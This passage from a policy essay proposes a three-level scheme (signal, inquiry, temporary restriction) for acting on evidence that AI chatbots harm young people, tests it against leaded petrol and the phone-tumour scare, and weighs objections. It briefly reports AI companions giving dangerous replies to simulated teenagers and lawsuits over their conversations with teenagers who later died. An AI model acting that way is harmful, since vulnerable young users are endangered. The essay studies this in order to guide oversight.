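Finally, researchers would test remedies while others were still investigating the harm. At present they usually have to show that a product is harmful before anyone lets them try a fix, but a trial of a fix can also reveal the harm. If a company gave a randomly chosen half of its teenage users a firm evening cut-off and they slept better than the other half, that would be evidence that late-night use had been harming their sleep. If they slept no better, late-night use might still be harmful, since the teenagers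 may have moved to another chatbot.

Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products, would give the public a larger role. It argues that laboratory tests and population surveys miss many digital harms because each user gets a different version of the product. Its members would report their own experiences, and the organisation would help them collect and interpret data and campaign for change. Serious early reports would go on a "Bad if true" list, an idea adapted from lists of suspect chemicals. An entry would mean that a possible harm deserves study, and entries would move up, down or off the list as evidence arrived. Scientists could cite the list when applying for funding, and designers could start on safer versions.

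The list would help most with harms that nobody is studying, but it could also frighten people for a long time. A fear that mobile phones cause brain tumours might have stayed on it for two decades, and the MMR scare shows that parents can act on a suspicion that no government has endorsed. Volunteers will already suspect a problem, so their reports can show that something happens but not how often.

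### Three levels of response

No government has yet agreed in advance what evidence about AI and young people would lead to what action. One workable scheme would have three levels, with rules for entering and leaving each one.

| Level | What triggers it | What follows | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Several similar reports of severe harm, or a change in a yearly survey too large to be chance after correction for repeated testing | The suspicion goes on a public list, and the company must keep the relevant data | Analysts trace it to more users or more reporting, or a year passes with no further evidence |
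| Inquiry | Two sources with different weaknesses point the same way, or records show how a product contributed to one severe case | Independent investigators get company data and must study the group named in the warning | The investigators answer the question, or publish what they would need to answer it |
| Temporary restriction | A study that deals with self-selection finds harm, or the harm is irreversible, its mechanism is documented and the company withholds data | Under-18s lose the feature, not the whole product, at different times in different places where possible | It expires after a year unless officials renew it and publish their reasons |

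Leaded petrol is a test of whether the scheme would have caught a real harm. In 1925 the United States went through something very like these levels, with a halt in sales and an inquiry. But the inquiry covered only adults, and sales resumed. Under the scheme, investigators would have had to study the population Henderson had warned about. They could not have found lower IQs in 1926, when few children had breathed much lead, so the restriction might well have lapsed. But the inquiry would have stayed open until someone measured lead in children. Without the 26 years in which nobody looked, the tooth study's findings would have come in about 1953.

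Mobile phones show how the scheme would handle a probable false alarm. Hardell's team found a link between long-term use and brain tumours in several studies, which is enough for a signal. But all the studies asked patients about their phone use after diagnosis, so they shared a weakness and would count as one source. If officials had counted them separately, they would have opened a full inquiry because of a single flaw. Even an inquiry would have done little damage, because the cancer registries already existed and showed no general rise in tumours, and the evidence would never have reached the level for a restriction. The suspicion would still have taken until about 2024 to fade, because a cohort study of a slow-developing disease has to run for many years.

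By 2025, there was enough evidence about AI companions to justify an inquiry. Lawsuits had produced records of their conversations with teenagers who later died, and tests with simulated teenagers had found dangerous replies. The US Federal Trade Commission started an inquiry that September. No study yet shows harm in a way that would meet the usual standard for a restriction. Restricting particular products might still be justified if the mechanism of harm is documented and the company withholds data.

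### Objections

The most serious objection to monitoring is that it could drive teenagers away from help. In interviews reported in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), one expert argued that no young person would willingly use a platform that logged every conversation for parents, and another wanted to involve parents only as a last resort. Many parents wanted more visibility, and one expected an immediate call if their child wrote a suicidal message. Most of this dispute concerns alerts about individual children. A warning system needs counts, such as the number of 13-year-olds who discussed self-harm last month, and companies can supply these without showing anyone a conversation. Cohort studies that link to participants' real accounts do need consent from both the young person and the parent. Counts may not be enough for an inquest, where a coroner could need to read the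 messages themselves, including those of the child's friends.

The system could also restrict harmless products. Suppose it restricts 80 percent of harmful products and 10 percent of harmless ones. If 58 of every 100 suspicions are correct, as in Mazur's collection of old controversies, it would restrict about 46 harmful products and 4 harmless ones. If only 10 are correct, it would restrict 8 harmful products and 9 harmless ones, so more than half of its restrictions would be mistakes. Nobody knows which figure is closer for AI, so restrictions should be narrow and temporary.

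Restrictions also have drawbacks when the product is useful. In *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), OpenAI reports that nearly 9 in 10 teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week, and compares keeping them off AI to keeping an earlier generation off the internet. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, but the trial in Sierra Leone suggests that the benefits can be real. They are a good reason not to ban chatbots for under-18s, but a weak reason not to restrict a single feature such as romantic companions, which pupils don't need for learning.

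Companies will resist handing over data, citing privacy and trade secrets. Orben and Matias's lower threshold might persuade some to cooperate, but somebody has to judge what counts as obstruction, and a small company without lawyers or analysts could look obstructive when it is just slow. Fines would be a more reliable incentive. The preservation orders in Britain show that companies comply when a regulator with legal powers makes a specific request.

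The system would also need to settle who decides, because expert bodies may disagree. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, report that professional scientific organisations have examined social media and adolescent mental health and reached different conclusions and policy recommendations. Having one body both measure the harm and choose the response would hide that disagreement. Statisticians can judge whether a change is larger than chance would produce, but how many false alarms are worth one early warning is a political choice. A panel that includes parents, teenagers and clinicians could set the thresholds for a warning before concerns arise about any particular product, and elected governments could then decide on restrictions and be accountable for them.
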